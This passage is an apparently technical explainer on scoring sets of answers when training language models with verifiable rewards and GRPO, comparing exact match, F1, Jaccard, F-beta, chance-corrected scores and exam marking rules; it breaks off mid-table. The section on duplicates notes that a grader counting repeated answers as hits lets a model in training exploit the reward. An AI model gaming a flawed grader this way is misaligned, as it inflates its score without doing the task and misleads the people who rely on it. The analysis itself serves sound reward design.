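# Set-valued rewards for questions with several acceptable answers

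## Questions with several acceptable answers, and how models are trained on answer keys

A set-valued reward is a scoring rule for training language models. It scores the whole set of answers a model gives to a question, whereas an ordinary reward scores a single answer. Sets matter because many questions in medicine, science and law have more than one acceptable answer, or have one true answer that the available facts do not settle. Some researchers train models with these rewards. Others leave the model unchanged and use conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that turns the model's scores into answer sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

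The full answer to a **list-all question** is every acceptable entry. For example, a hospital coder reads a discharge summary, the document a doctor writes when a patient goes home, and must record every code from the International Classification of Diseases that applies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this job in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* A small example in their prompts has three correct codes, all of which belong in the record: 276.2 for acidosis, 401.9 for hypertension and 584.9 for acute kidney failure.

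In an **any-one question**, any one of the accepted options is a complete answer. An example is a multiple-choice item from a licensing exam for which the official key accepts option 1 or option 4.

The last patient has a fever, is underweight and is coughing up blood. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows the output of a model that reasoned about such a case and gave tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. If the patient has exactly one of these diseases, the question has one true answer, but the symptoms are not enough to determine it. This makes it an **uncertain single-answer question**.

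The *answer key* is the set of answers recorded as acceptable for a question. The *answer set* is the set of answers the model gives. A *hit* is an answer in the answer set that matches an entry in the key. Each entry counts once, so if "acidosis" is in the key, a model that repeats it three times scores one hit.

Suppose the model gives three answers to each question. For the discharge summary, all three codes are correct, and leaving any of them out would be a mistake. For the exam item, the model answers with options 1, 2 and 4. Options 1 and 4 are both acceptable, but either would be enough alone, so one of them is redundant, and option 2 is wrong. For the coughing patient, only one of the three diseases can be correct. The list is a hedge, but it may be a useful one. If the confidences are accurate, tuberculosis alone is right 40% of the time, tuberculosis and pneumonia together cover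 70% of such cases, and the full list covers all of them.

No single reward works well for all of these cases. Giving one point per hit is sensible for the codes, but it rewards redundant answers on the exam item and ever longer lists for the patient, since adding a fourth disease can only raise the chance of a hit. A reward that credits only a single acceptable answer suits the exam item, but it would give no credit for the complete code list and would force a guess about the patient.

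The subject matter does not determine which situation applies either. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The patient may have appendicitis or a kidney stone, and the doctor does not yet know which, but a blood count and a urinalysis are both appropriate tests. For this visit, "What does the patient have?" is an uncertain single-answer question, "Which tests are appropriate?" is a list-all question, and "Name an appropriate test" is an any-one question. How a dataset is scored can also change the type of question. DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions, includes a differential diagnosis for each patient, which is a list of the conditions that are plausible given the information available. Puri and colleagues count every condition on that list as correct, which makes this a list-all question even though a patient may have only one of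 the diseases.

### What official answer keys look like

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 11 Japanese licensing examinations for health professions, with answer keys taken from the health ministry's documents. The researchers test models on 12,484 recent questions, of which 9,719 have a single-answer key, 2,714 have a multi-answer key and 51 ask for a number. The multi-answer share ranges from 7% of the nursing questions to 47% of the pharmacy questions.

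Scoring is exact and gives no partial credit. The formats work like this:

| Key on record | Meaning | Answer sets that earn the mark |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | One option | {3} |
| {2, 4} | Both options together | {2, 4} |
| {1} or {4} | Either option alone | {1}, {4} |
| {2, 4} or {3, 4} | Either pair | {2, 4}, {3, 4} |
| {A, B, D, E} or {B, D, E} | Either complete set | {A, B, D, E}, {B, D, E} |

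Only 95 questions, 0.8% of the total, have keys that list alternatives, but these keys contain distinctions that a single list of acceptable options would lose. Under the key {1} or {4}, a model that names both acceptable options gets no mark, because {1, 4} matches neither alternative. The key {2, 4} or {3, 4} combines two of the situations, since option 4 is compulsory and either 2 or 3 completes the answer. Merging it into {2, 3, 4} would require a triple that the ministry's key does not accept. In the last row, option A is harmless but unnecessary.

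In the data files, "2 and 4" differs from "2 or 4" only by an extra layer of nesting. This is easy to get wrong, and Xun and colleagues logged 548 clean-up edits to multi-answer formatting while preparing the corpus. They also dropped 93 questions from scoring, including some for which the ministry had ruled several answers acceptable without committing to a definite key. The test therefore excludes some of the most clearly multi-answer questions.

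The file stores single-answer questions that involve uncertainty in the same format as questions of plain fact. One item from the 2024 physician examination describes a 43-year-old woman who has noticed that her right eye is red. She has no symptoms, no discharge and no history of injury, and the item asks which diagnosis is most likely. The key is the single option D, a subconjunctival haemorrhage (a small bleed under the surface of the eye). Because the item asks for the "most likely" diagnosis, it can have one recorded answer even though the diagnosis is uncertain.

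Xun and colleagues removed the images from 2,579 questions in the same benchmark and asked the questions again. They kept the same answer keys, though on many questions the remaining text no longer settled the answer. GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of these questions and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%. When told to guess on the questions they had declined, the two models were right 25.0% and 24.5% of the time, against about 20% for random choice. The refusals were therefore mostly reasonable. The benchmark still counts a refusal as a wrong answer, to stop models from raising their accuracy by skipping hard questions, so a guess never scores worse than a refusal.

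Any answer key needs a *grader* to decide which answers match it. The grader can be a string matcher, a rule or another language model. JMed48k uses fixed rules that recognise an option's letter or its full text. The rules do not split a string at commas, so a model gets no credit for writing a correct pair as the single string "2, 4", which is outside the required output format.

### Training on an answer key: RLVR and GRPO

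Developers use answer keys to train language models as well as to evaluate them. A language model produces text by random sampling, so eight attempts at one question may give eight different responses, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring responses more likely in future. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores each response by checking it, for instance against an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name for the last stage of its training recipe. The usual reward, as defined in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the recorded one and 0 otherwise.

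A common way to turn these scores into a change in the model is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In that work the scores came from a second, learned model rather than from a key, but the procedure carries over unchanged:

1. Sample a group of G responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Wang and colleagues used 8 per discharge summary.
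2. Score each response, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, μ.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the rewards spread.
5. Update the model, so that responses with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable. Two safeguards limit how far the model moves: a cap on the change that any one response can cause, and a penalty for drifting from a reference version.

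The number that comes out of steps 3 and 4 is the response's *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

If two responses out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, so if a response lists three right codes and one wrong code and still scores above the group's average, the update reinforces the wrong code along with the right ones.

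Only differences within the group teach the model anything. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G responses are right, the update points from the average wrong response towards the average right one, and its strength is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split and zero when the responses are all right or all wrong. When all the rewards are the same, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) If the model's chance of success on a question is p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. A question that the model gets right one time in twenty therefore gives no signal in about two-thirds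 of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded success rates that, with right-or-wrong rewards, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal across the 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset. A reward that gives partial credit should reduce this share, because a set with two of the three codes and a set with only one can then receive different scores, though both are incomplete.

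With partial credit, a response can keep the same reward but have a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in another. Wang and colleagues reward each code set by its F1 score, which combines the share of the model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that the model gave. On the three-code discharge summary, a response with all three codes gets 1, a response with two of them and no errors gets 0.8, and a response with only one gets 0.5. The two-code response has an advantage of +2.65 in a group with seven one-code responses and −2.65 in a group with seven complete responses. The two advantages are equal in size even though the reward gap is 0.3 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Multiplying every reward by ten would also leave the advantages unchanged.

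A reward can favour shorter or longer sets of answers only where the model already varies how many answers it gives. If all eight responses list three diagnoses, their rewards may differ because the diagnoses differ, but the group contains no evidence on whether two or four diagnoses would have scored better.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division, so a small difference in reward produces a small update. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the drawback is that questions the model nearly always fails count for less in training, although a rare success on one may be valuable to learn from. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one success in eight produces an update about 66% as strong as an evenly split group does with the division, and 44% as strong without it. In their simulated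 run on 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled.

### A correct answer that is missing from the key

Suppose the training data for the earlier exam item, which accepts option 1 or option 4, lists only option 1 as correct. Of eight sampled responses, five choose option 1 and three choose option 4, so all eight are correct. With the full key, every response would earn 1, all the advantages would be zero, and the group would not change the model's choices. With the one-answer key, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so responses with option 1 have an advantage of +0.77 and those with option 4 have −1.29. The update therefore treats option 4 as an error. The update is also strong, because the model divides its choices between two correct answers and GRPO learns most from split groups. The standard deviation here is close to its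 maximum of 0.5.

On a list-all question, a model trained on an incomplete key learns to leave out correct answers. If the key for the discharge summary holds only 276.2, the complete and correct list of three codes gets an F1 of 0.5, while 276.2 alone gets an F1 of 1.

Training on an answer key can narrow a model's answers even when the key is correct. Suppose a model sees many patients like the one who coughs up blood, must name one disease for each, and earns 1 when it names the disease the patient turned out to have. If it names tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis in proportion to their probabilities, it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. If it always says tuberculosis, it is right 40% of the time. Because it can name only one disease, it earns the most by always naming the most probable one, and training pushes it towards doing so. Puri and colleagues argue that single-answer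 training in general suppresses plausible alternatives until the model keeps repeating one dominant answer, and they cite several earlier papers that document this collapse under right-or-wrong rewards.

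## Exact match, precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard as rewards

A reward for answer sets has to combine two kinds of error, wrong answers and missing ones, in a single number. Suppose a list-all question has the key {A, B, C} and the model answers {A, B, D, E}. The answer set contains two hits (A and B) and two wrong answers (D and E), and it misses one entry (C). The common scores rate it very differently:

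| Score | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the answer set equals the key, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Precision | Hits divided by answers given | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Hits divided by entries in the key | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Jaccard | Hits divided by the distinct answers in the answer set and the key together | 2/5 = 0.40 |

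Precision and recall are easy to maximise separately. The answer {A} has a precision of 1 if A is acceptable, and a list of every possible answer has a recall of 1. Recall is the simplest coverage reward, because it increases with each correct answer and deducts nothing for wrong ones. F1 is high only when both are high, because it is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. A response with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

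### F-beta: how much a missed answer counts

F1 and Jaccard treat a wrong answer and a missed entry as equally bad. This is easiest to see with h for the number of hits, w for wrong answers and m for missed entries:

F1 = 2h / (2h + w + m)

Jaccard = h / (h + w + m)

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β. With P for precision and R for recall, it is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) = (1 + β²)h / ((1 + β²)h + w + β²m)

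A missed entry weighs β² times as much as a wrong answer, so it counts four times as much at β = 2 and a quarter as much at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the formula is F1. The answer set {A, B, D, E} scores 0.53 at β = 0.5 and 0.63 at β = 2.

The choice of β can change which response scores higher. With the same key, {A, B} is incomplete but has no wrong answers, while {A, B, C, D, E} is complete but has two. F1 is slightly higher for the shorter response, at 0.80 against 0.75. At β = 2 the longer response scores higher, at 0.88 against 0.71, and at β = 0.5 the shorter one does, at 0.91 against 0.65.

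### F1 and Jaccard: the same order with different spacing

Either score can be worked out from the other:

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

In the running example, Jaccard is 0.4, so F1 is 2 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57. F1 rises whenever Jaccard rises, so both rank the responses to a question in the same order, but the gaps between scores differ. A small gain in Jaccard raises F1 by about twice as much near zero overlap and about half as much near a perfect match. F1 therefore gives partly correct sets more reward and leaves a smaller gap than Jaccard between a good set and a perfect one.

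In GRPO, the advantages depend on the distances between the rewards in a group. The table shows four sampled responses to the question with key {A, B, C}. Each reward is followed by its advantage in brackets.

| Response | Exact match | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.22) | 1 (+1.47) |
| {A, B, D} | 0 (−0.58) | 0.67 (+0.30) | 0.50 (+0.07) |
| {A, B, D, E} | 0 (−0.58) | 0.57 (+0.03) | 0.40 (−0.21) |
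| {D, E} | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.55) | 0 (−1.33) |

Exact match pushes the model away from {A, B, D} as strongly as from {D, E}, which contains no correct answers. F1 and Jaccard rank all four responses in the same order but have opposite effects on {A, B, D, E}. The update makes this response slightly more likely under F1, where its score is just above the group's mean, and less likely under Jaccard, where its score is below the mean. In another group, both scores could change its probability in the same direction.

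Some training methods depend even more on the sign of the advantage. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant of GRPO that learns only from responses with a positive advantage. In the group above, it would learn from three responses under F1, two under Jaccard and one under exact match. In the paper's experiments on mathematics and question answering, the variant matched or beat standard GRPO, with the clearest gains where the standard methods collapsed during training. The experiments did not compare F1 with Jaccard, so the example shows only which responses such a method would learn from under each score.

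### Averaging over questions

The shared order holds for responses to one question, but it may not hold when scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose two questions each have two correct answers. One model gives only one answer to each question, a correct one, and another gets one question fully right and the other fully wrong. Both have a mean Jaccard score of 0.50, but the first model has a higher mean F1 (0.67 to 0.50) and the second has a higher mean exact match score (0.50 to 0).

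There are two ways to compute F1 over a collection. *Per-response F1* scores each answer set separately and averages the scores. *Pooled F1*, also called micro-F1, adds up the hits, answers and key entries across the collection and computes one score from the totals. Suppose a model codes two discharge summaries. The first has one correct code, and the model lists only that code. The second has ten, and the model lists ten codes, four of them correct. The per-response scores are 1 and 0.4, which average 0.70. The pooled score, from 5 hits, 11 answers and 11 key entries, is 0.45. It is lower because the second summary contributes most of the codes.

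GRPO needs a separate reward for each response, so it trains on per-response F1. Pooled F1 reported afterwards measures something slightly different from the training reward. It counts every code equally, while in per-response F1 one code on a short summary can matter as much as several on a long one.

A pooled F1 can also be fairly high when a model barely distinguishes yes cases from no cases. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, asked ten models 10,164 yes-no questions about whether people in a given country typically use a given word. The correct answer was yes for exactly half of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never answered yes and had a precision of 0.864, a recall of 0.015 and an F1 of 0.029. Ministral 3 8B answered yes to most questions and had a precision of 0.515, a recall of 0.910 and an F1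 of 0.658. Both models answered only slightly more than half of the questions correctly.

Kawasaki compared the models with a coin flip, which has an F1 of 0.50. A model that always said yes would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.67. Only two of the ten models beat that. Always saying yes scores this well because F1, like Jaccard, doesn't count correct "no" answers.

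### Word-level F1

Some developers use word-level F1, which compares the words in one answer with the words in one recorded answer, not sets of answers. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models that look up documents while they reason. The formula is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two strings. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose it as a moderately strict alternative to exact match, which requires the two strings to be identical after minor clean-up. The full reward also includes a score for the evidence the model collects. A different language model answers the question after reading only that evidence, and its answer is also scored with word-level F1.

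Partial credit for matching words makes sense when a correct answer can include or omit a few of them, such as a person's middle name. It is much less reliable for technical terms. If the recorded answer is "acute kidney failure", the synonym "acute renal failure" and a different condition, "chronic kidney failure", both score 0.67. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" are synonyms but score 0 against each other because they share no words.

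Word-level F1 also distorts scores if a developer applies it to a whole list at once. Suppose the key contains acidosis, hypertension and acute kidney failure, five words in all. A model that gives only "acute kidney failure" has a word-level F1 of 0.75, while one that gives only "acidosis" has 0.33. Each has found one of the three conditions, so F1 over whole answers is 0.50 for both. A reward for answer sets should therefore match complete answers before counting them.

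### Duplicates and empty keys

Suppose the key has three codes and the model writes the same correct code three times. If the grader removes duplicates first, precision is 1, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50. If it counts every repetition as an answer but only one as a hit, F1 falls to 0.33. If it also counts every repetition as a hit, the response gets an F1 of 1 for finding a third of the codes, and a model in training could learn to exploit this. Synonyms raise the same problem, since "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" are one answer written twice. The grader has to merge them before it counts, so that they score as one hit and not as a hit and a mistake.

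An empty key means the correct response is to give no answers, as when the question is "Which of these drugs should the patient stop taking?" and the patient can safely continue all of them. If the model also gives no answers, precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard are all zero divided by zero. The sensible convention is to score this case as 1, because the two sets are identical. If a program returns 0 instead, every response to the question scores 0, so the question gives no training signal.

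Even with the right convention, such questions allow no partial credit. One wrong answer and ten wrong answers both score 0, so the model can learn to give no answers only if at least one response in the group gave none.

### Correction for chance

When there are few options to choose from, a model can score well by guessing. Kawasaki also asked the ten models to select every word used in a given country from a list of 2 to 20 options, and he corrected the Jaccard score for the overlap that random choice would produce:

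J_adj = (J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J])

Here E[J] is the expected Jaccard score of a random selection, which is approximately st / (N(s + t) − st) for a key with s entries, an answer set with t answers and N options in total. A perfect answer still scores 1, and an answer no better than chance scores 0. Kawasaki also sets negative values to 0.

With eight options, the answer set {A, B, D, E} and the key {A, B, C} have a Jaccard score of 0.40. The score expected by chance is 0.27, so the corrected score is 0.18. With a hundred options, the expected score is 0.02 and the corrected score is 0.39. Selecting all eight options gives an uncorrected Jaccard score of 0.38 and an F1 of 0.55, but a corrected Jaccard score of 0.

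Unlike converting Jaccard to F1, this correction can change how responses to one question rank, because the expected overlap grows with the number of answers given. Before correction, {A, B, D, E} scores 0.40 and {A} scores 0.33. With eight options, their corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.26. As a reward, corrected Jaccard would therefore penalize long answer sets more. Setting negative values to 0 would give a response slightly worse than chance the same reward as one that is entirely wrong. It also stops unlucky guesses from cancelling lucky ones in averages, which helps explain why Kawasaki's guessing baseline still averaged 0.137.

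Applying the same correction to every response to a question has no effect in GRPO, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards equally leaves the advantages unchanged. Tan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?*, use such a correction in EgoGears, a benchmark of questions about videos recorded by people walking or running outdoors. They calculate how often a random choice of the right number of options would match the key exactly, and rescale a model's accuracy so that a score at this rate becomes 0.

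Correcting for guessing helps when comparing types of question. InternVL3.5-241B answered 40.2% of one type and 12.2% of another correctly. Guessing would get 12.6% and 1.8% right, so the corrected scores are 31.6 and 10.6.

### How exams score multiple answers

The Japanese licensing exams described earlier give a mark only for an exact match. JEE (Advanced), the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology, gives partial credit, but only to answer sets with no wrong options. In the multi-select questions of JEE (Advanced) (2026) Paper 1, one or more of four options are correct. A complete and correct selection earns 4 marks. An incomplete selection with no wrong options earns 1 mark per option chosen, a blank answer earns 0, and any selection with a wrong option loses 1 mark. Paper 2 uses the same rule. In 2025 the penalty was 2 marks, according to the education website CollegeDekho's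 *JEE Advanced 2025 Exam Pattern*.

For a question with options A to D and the key {A, B, C}, the scores compare as follows:

| Answer set | Exact match | F1 | Jaccard | JEE marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | +2 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| {A, B, D} | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | −1 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −1 |
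| {D} | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Adding option D to a complete answer lowers the score by 0.14 under F1 and 0.25 under Jaccard. Under the exam's rule it lowers the score by 5 marks, which is more than the question is worth. F1 and Jaccard also score {A, B, C, D} above {A, B}, while the exam's rule does the reverse. Only the exam's rule scores a wrong answer differently from a blank one.

As a GRPO reward, the exam's rule would often behave like exact match. It would give the four responses in the earlier group rewards of 4, −1, −1 and −1. The advantages would then be +1.73 for the complete answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as under exact match. The rule would add information only when some responses were blank, or were incomplete but free of errors.

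*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests six other marking schemes from education on 31 language models, using only questions with a single correct answer. The table gives each scheme's rule for a question with n options. The last column shows how closely the scheme's ranking of the models agrees with their ranking by ordinary accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

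| Scheme | Score | Agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Elimination | Share of the wrong options that the model rules out, or 0 if it rules out the right one | 0.80 |
| Elimination with negative marking | 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for ruling out the right one | 0.80 |
| Confidence-based marking | +1, +2 or +3 if right and 0, −2 or −6 if wrong, depending on the confidence level stated | 0.95 |
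| Point allocation | Brier score, based on the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the number of options left when the model picks the right one | 0.86 |

Just rewording the instructions for ordinary accuracy gave an agreement of 0.93, so the rankings under negative marking and confidence-based marking are no more unusual than the ranking after that rewording.

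Elimination scoring is the closest of the six to answering with a set, because the options the model does not rule out form its answer set. If t of the n options remain and the right answer is among them, the score is (n − t)/(n − 1). With four options, leaving two earns 0.67, which is also the F1 of a two-answer set that contains the right answer. Leaving all four earns 0, while F1 would give 0.40.

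The two elimination schemes changed the ranking most, but part of the change seems to come from how willing a model is to rule options out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared first place on accuracy in ARC and came 18th on elimination. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.885 on accuracy but 0.142 on elimination, and it ruled out fewer options than any other model. ARC accuracies are also so close that small differences can move a model several places. The researchers changed only the instructions and the scoring and did not train any model on these schemes, so the results do not show how a model would adapt if one were used as a reward.

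### Partial credit that barely changes a leaderboard

Exact match and mean Jaccard ranked models in nearly the same order on EgoGears. Tan and colleagues used both to score 29 model configurations on 567 questions about single videos, and 31 on 1,487 questions that use several video clips or a whole recording. Jaccard scores were higher by a median of 9.2 percentage points on the single-video questions and 18.3 points on the others, but the rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.98 on both sets. The researchers concluded that their findings did not depend on how strict the score was.

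That is good evidence about how to compare finished models, but weak evidence about which score to train on. A leaderboard averages over hundreds of questions, whereas GRPO compares several responses by one model to the same question. On the larger set, Qwen3.5-9B without explicit reasoning scored 10.9% on exact match and 30.4% on Jaccard, so nearly two-thirds of its Jaccard credit came from partly correct answers. Those answers hardly affect the model's place on the leaderboard, but exact match would give them the same reward as a completely wrong answer.

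EgoGears also fixes the number of answers by stating in the prompt exactly how many options to select. When the answer set and the key are the same size, each wrong answer means one missed correct answer, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. A model cannot improve its score by adding or leaving out a doubtful option.

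## How many answers each reward makes it worth giving

A model answers without seeing the key, so the best number of answers to give depends on how likely each candidate is to be right. To find that number, we assume that the model's probabilities are accurate and that training leads it to the answer set with the highest *expected reward*, the average reward over all the keys that might be correct. Both assumptions are optimistic for a language model, but they show whether each reward favors giving more or fewer answers.

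### One true answer and several candidates

Suppose a patient has exactly one of four diseases, with probabilities 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D. If the model names k diseases, it should name the k most likely, because that set has the greatest chance of containing the true one. Let S be their total probability.

When the key has one entry, a set of k answers contains it with probability S. If the set contains it, F1 is 2/(k + 1) and the Jaccard score is 1/k; otherwise both are 0. The expected reward is therefore S for coverage, 2S/(k + 1) for F1 and S/k for Jaccard. Exact match gives a reward only when k = 1.

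| Answers given | Coverage | F1 | Jaccard | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| A, B | 0.70 | **0.47** | 0.35 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |

The coverage reward is highest for the full list. F1 is highest for A and B, but a single guess and the full list each score only 0.07 less.

The rule for F1 comes from comparing a set with the same set plus one more answer. If the next answer has probability p, adding it changes the expected F1 from 2S/(k + 1) to 2(S + p)/(k + 2). The new value is higher when (S + p)(k + 1) > S(k + 2), which simplifies to

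p > S / (k + 1)

Disease B passes, since 0.30 is more than 0.40/2 = 0.20. Disease C fails, since 0.20 is less than 0.70/3 = 0.23. The model can stop at the first answer that fails. That answer's probability p is at most S/(k + 1), so S is at least (k + 1)p. Even if the model added the answer, the next threshold, (S + p)/(k + 2), would be at least p. The remaining answers are no likelier, so they would fail too. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) credits this stopping rule to del Coz and colleagues (2009).

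Under F1, a second answer is therefore worth giving when it is more than half as likely as the first, which is impossible if the first has a probability above two-thirds. For the patient who coughs up blood, with tuberculosis at 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each, the expected F1 is 0.40 for one answer, 0.47 for two and 0.50 for three, so it is best to give all three.

Under Jaccard, adding an answer with probability p changes the expected score from S/k to (S + p)/(k + 1), which is an improvement only if p > S/k. S/k is the average probability of the answers already in the set, and the next answer is no likelier than any of them. A second answer therefore never raises the expected Jaccard score on a question of this kind, and at best leaves it unchanged, when all the answers are equally likely.

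*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) treats all these rewards as one family. If a set of k answers earns g(k) when it contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is g(k) × S, where S is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The best set of each size holds the k likeliest answers, so with n candidates there are only n sets to compare, although the number of possible sets grows exponentially with n. The best set overall therefore always includes the likeliest answer, so it contains the truth at least as often as the best single guess does, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*.

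Mortier and colleagues argue that g(k) should be above 1/k for every k greater than 1. In their example, ten of 100 classes each have probability 0.1. With g(k) = 1/k, the expected reward is 0.1 for naming one of the ten or all ten, so the reward gives no reason to report the uncertainty. F1 meets their condition, and its expected reward is 0.10 for one answer and 0.18 for all ten.

Less helpfully, F1 also rewards long lists when a model knows almost nothing. With 100 diseases at probability 0.01 each, a single guess has an expected F1 of 0.01 and the full list has 0.02. The bar S/(k + 1) is low because S is low. A set that misses the true answer scores 0 however long it is, so extra answers lower the score only in the rare case where the short list would have been right.

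### What a correct pair should be worth

*Credal classifiers* return several classes when the data do not support a single one. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives a score for these sets from a betting game. The house pays 1 for a correct class and nothing for a wrong one, and it accepts only bets on single classes. A classifier that returns k classes can bet on one of them at random. If the true class is among the k, the bet wins with probability 1/k, whichever class that is, and no other way of picking guarantees as much. A set of k classes that contains the true one should therefore earn 1/k. This score, called *discounted accuracy*, equals Jaccard on an uncertain single-answer question.

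Zaffalon and colleagues then point out that this score ignores variation. A physician who always lists every possible disease has the same average discounted accuracy as one who names a disease at random, but the first earns the same small amount every time, while the second is usually wrong and sometimes right. People who dislike that variation should value the first physician more. The researchers represent this preference with a concave utility function, which gives a correct pair more than half the value of a correct single answer. They suggest a value between 0.6 and 0.8 for the pair and use 0.65 in their experiments, partly because F1 gives a correct pair 0.67.

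The two standard versions are *u65* and *u80*, which value a correct pair at 0.65 and 0.80. Both reward a correct set of k answers with a/k − (a − 1)/k², where a = 1.6 for u65 and a = 2.2 for u80. The journal version of the work is Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) describes u80 as a common way to compare credal classifiers with the accuracy of ordinary ones. The table gives the reward for a set that contains the true answer, followed in brackets by the expected reward for the patient with four possible diseases.

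| Answers given | Discounted accuracy | u65 | F1 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.40) | 1 (0.40) | 1 (0.40) | 1 (0.40) |
| 2 | 0.50 (0.35) | 0.65 (0.46) | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.80 (0.56) |
| 3 | 0.33 (0.30) | 0.47 (0.42) | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.60 (0.54) |
| 4 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.36 (0.36) | 0.40 (0.40) | 0.48 (0.48) |

F1 rewards hedging only slightly more than u65 does. Both u65 and u80 make two answers the best choice here, but u80 rewards hedging much more.

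The reward for giving two answers can decide which model scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues trained a credal classifier and an ordinary one on small samples of a two-class dataset. On the cases where the credal classifier returned both classes, the ordinary classifier was right between 59% and 65% of the time, depending on the sample size. The credal classifier scored slightly higher overall when returning both classes earned 0.65, but the ordinary classifier would have scored slightly higher had it earned 0.60.

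Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, know of no practical method for choosing this value, and propose asking users. They use the same formula and let a, which they call θ, range from 1 to 3. At θ = 1 a correct pair is worth 0.50, and at θ = 3 it is worth as much as a correct single answer. Their procedure shows a user the results of two classifiers and asks which is better, and each reply rules out half of the remaining range. Suppose one classifier gives only single answers and is right 80% of the time, while the other gives a correct single answer 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time. A user who finds them equally good values a correct pair at 0.75, because 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80.

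Zaffalon and colleagues also found that the advantage of reliable answers fades when someone cares about the total over many predictions, since good and bad luck average out. They contrast a patient who wants one diagnosis with an online trader who makes many trades a day. A model that maximises average reward is in the trader's position, so the reward has to include any preference for dependable sets over lucky guesses.

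### Several correct answers

On a list-all question, more than one answer can be correct, which makes longer lists more attractive. Suppose codes A, B and C apply to a discharge summary independently, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. There are eight possible keys, and the table gives the F1 of three answer sets against each.

| Key | Probability | {A} | {A, B} | {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
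| {A, B, C} | 0.135 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0.315 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| {A, C} | 0.135 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| {A} | 0.315 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| {B, C} | 0.015 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
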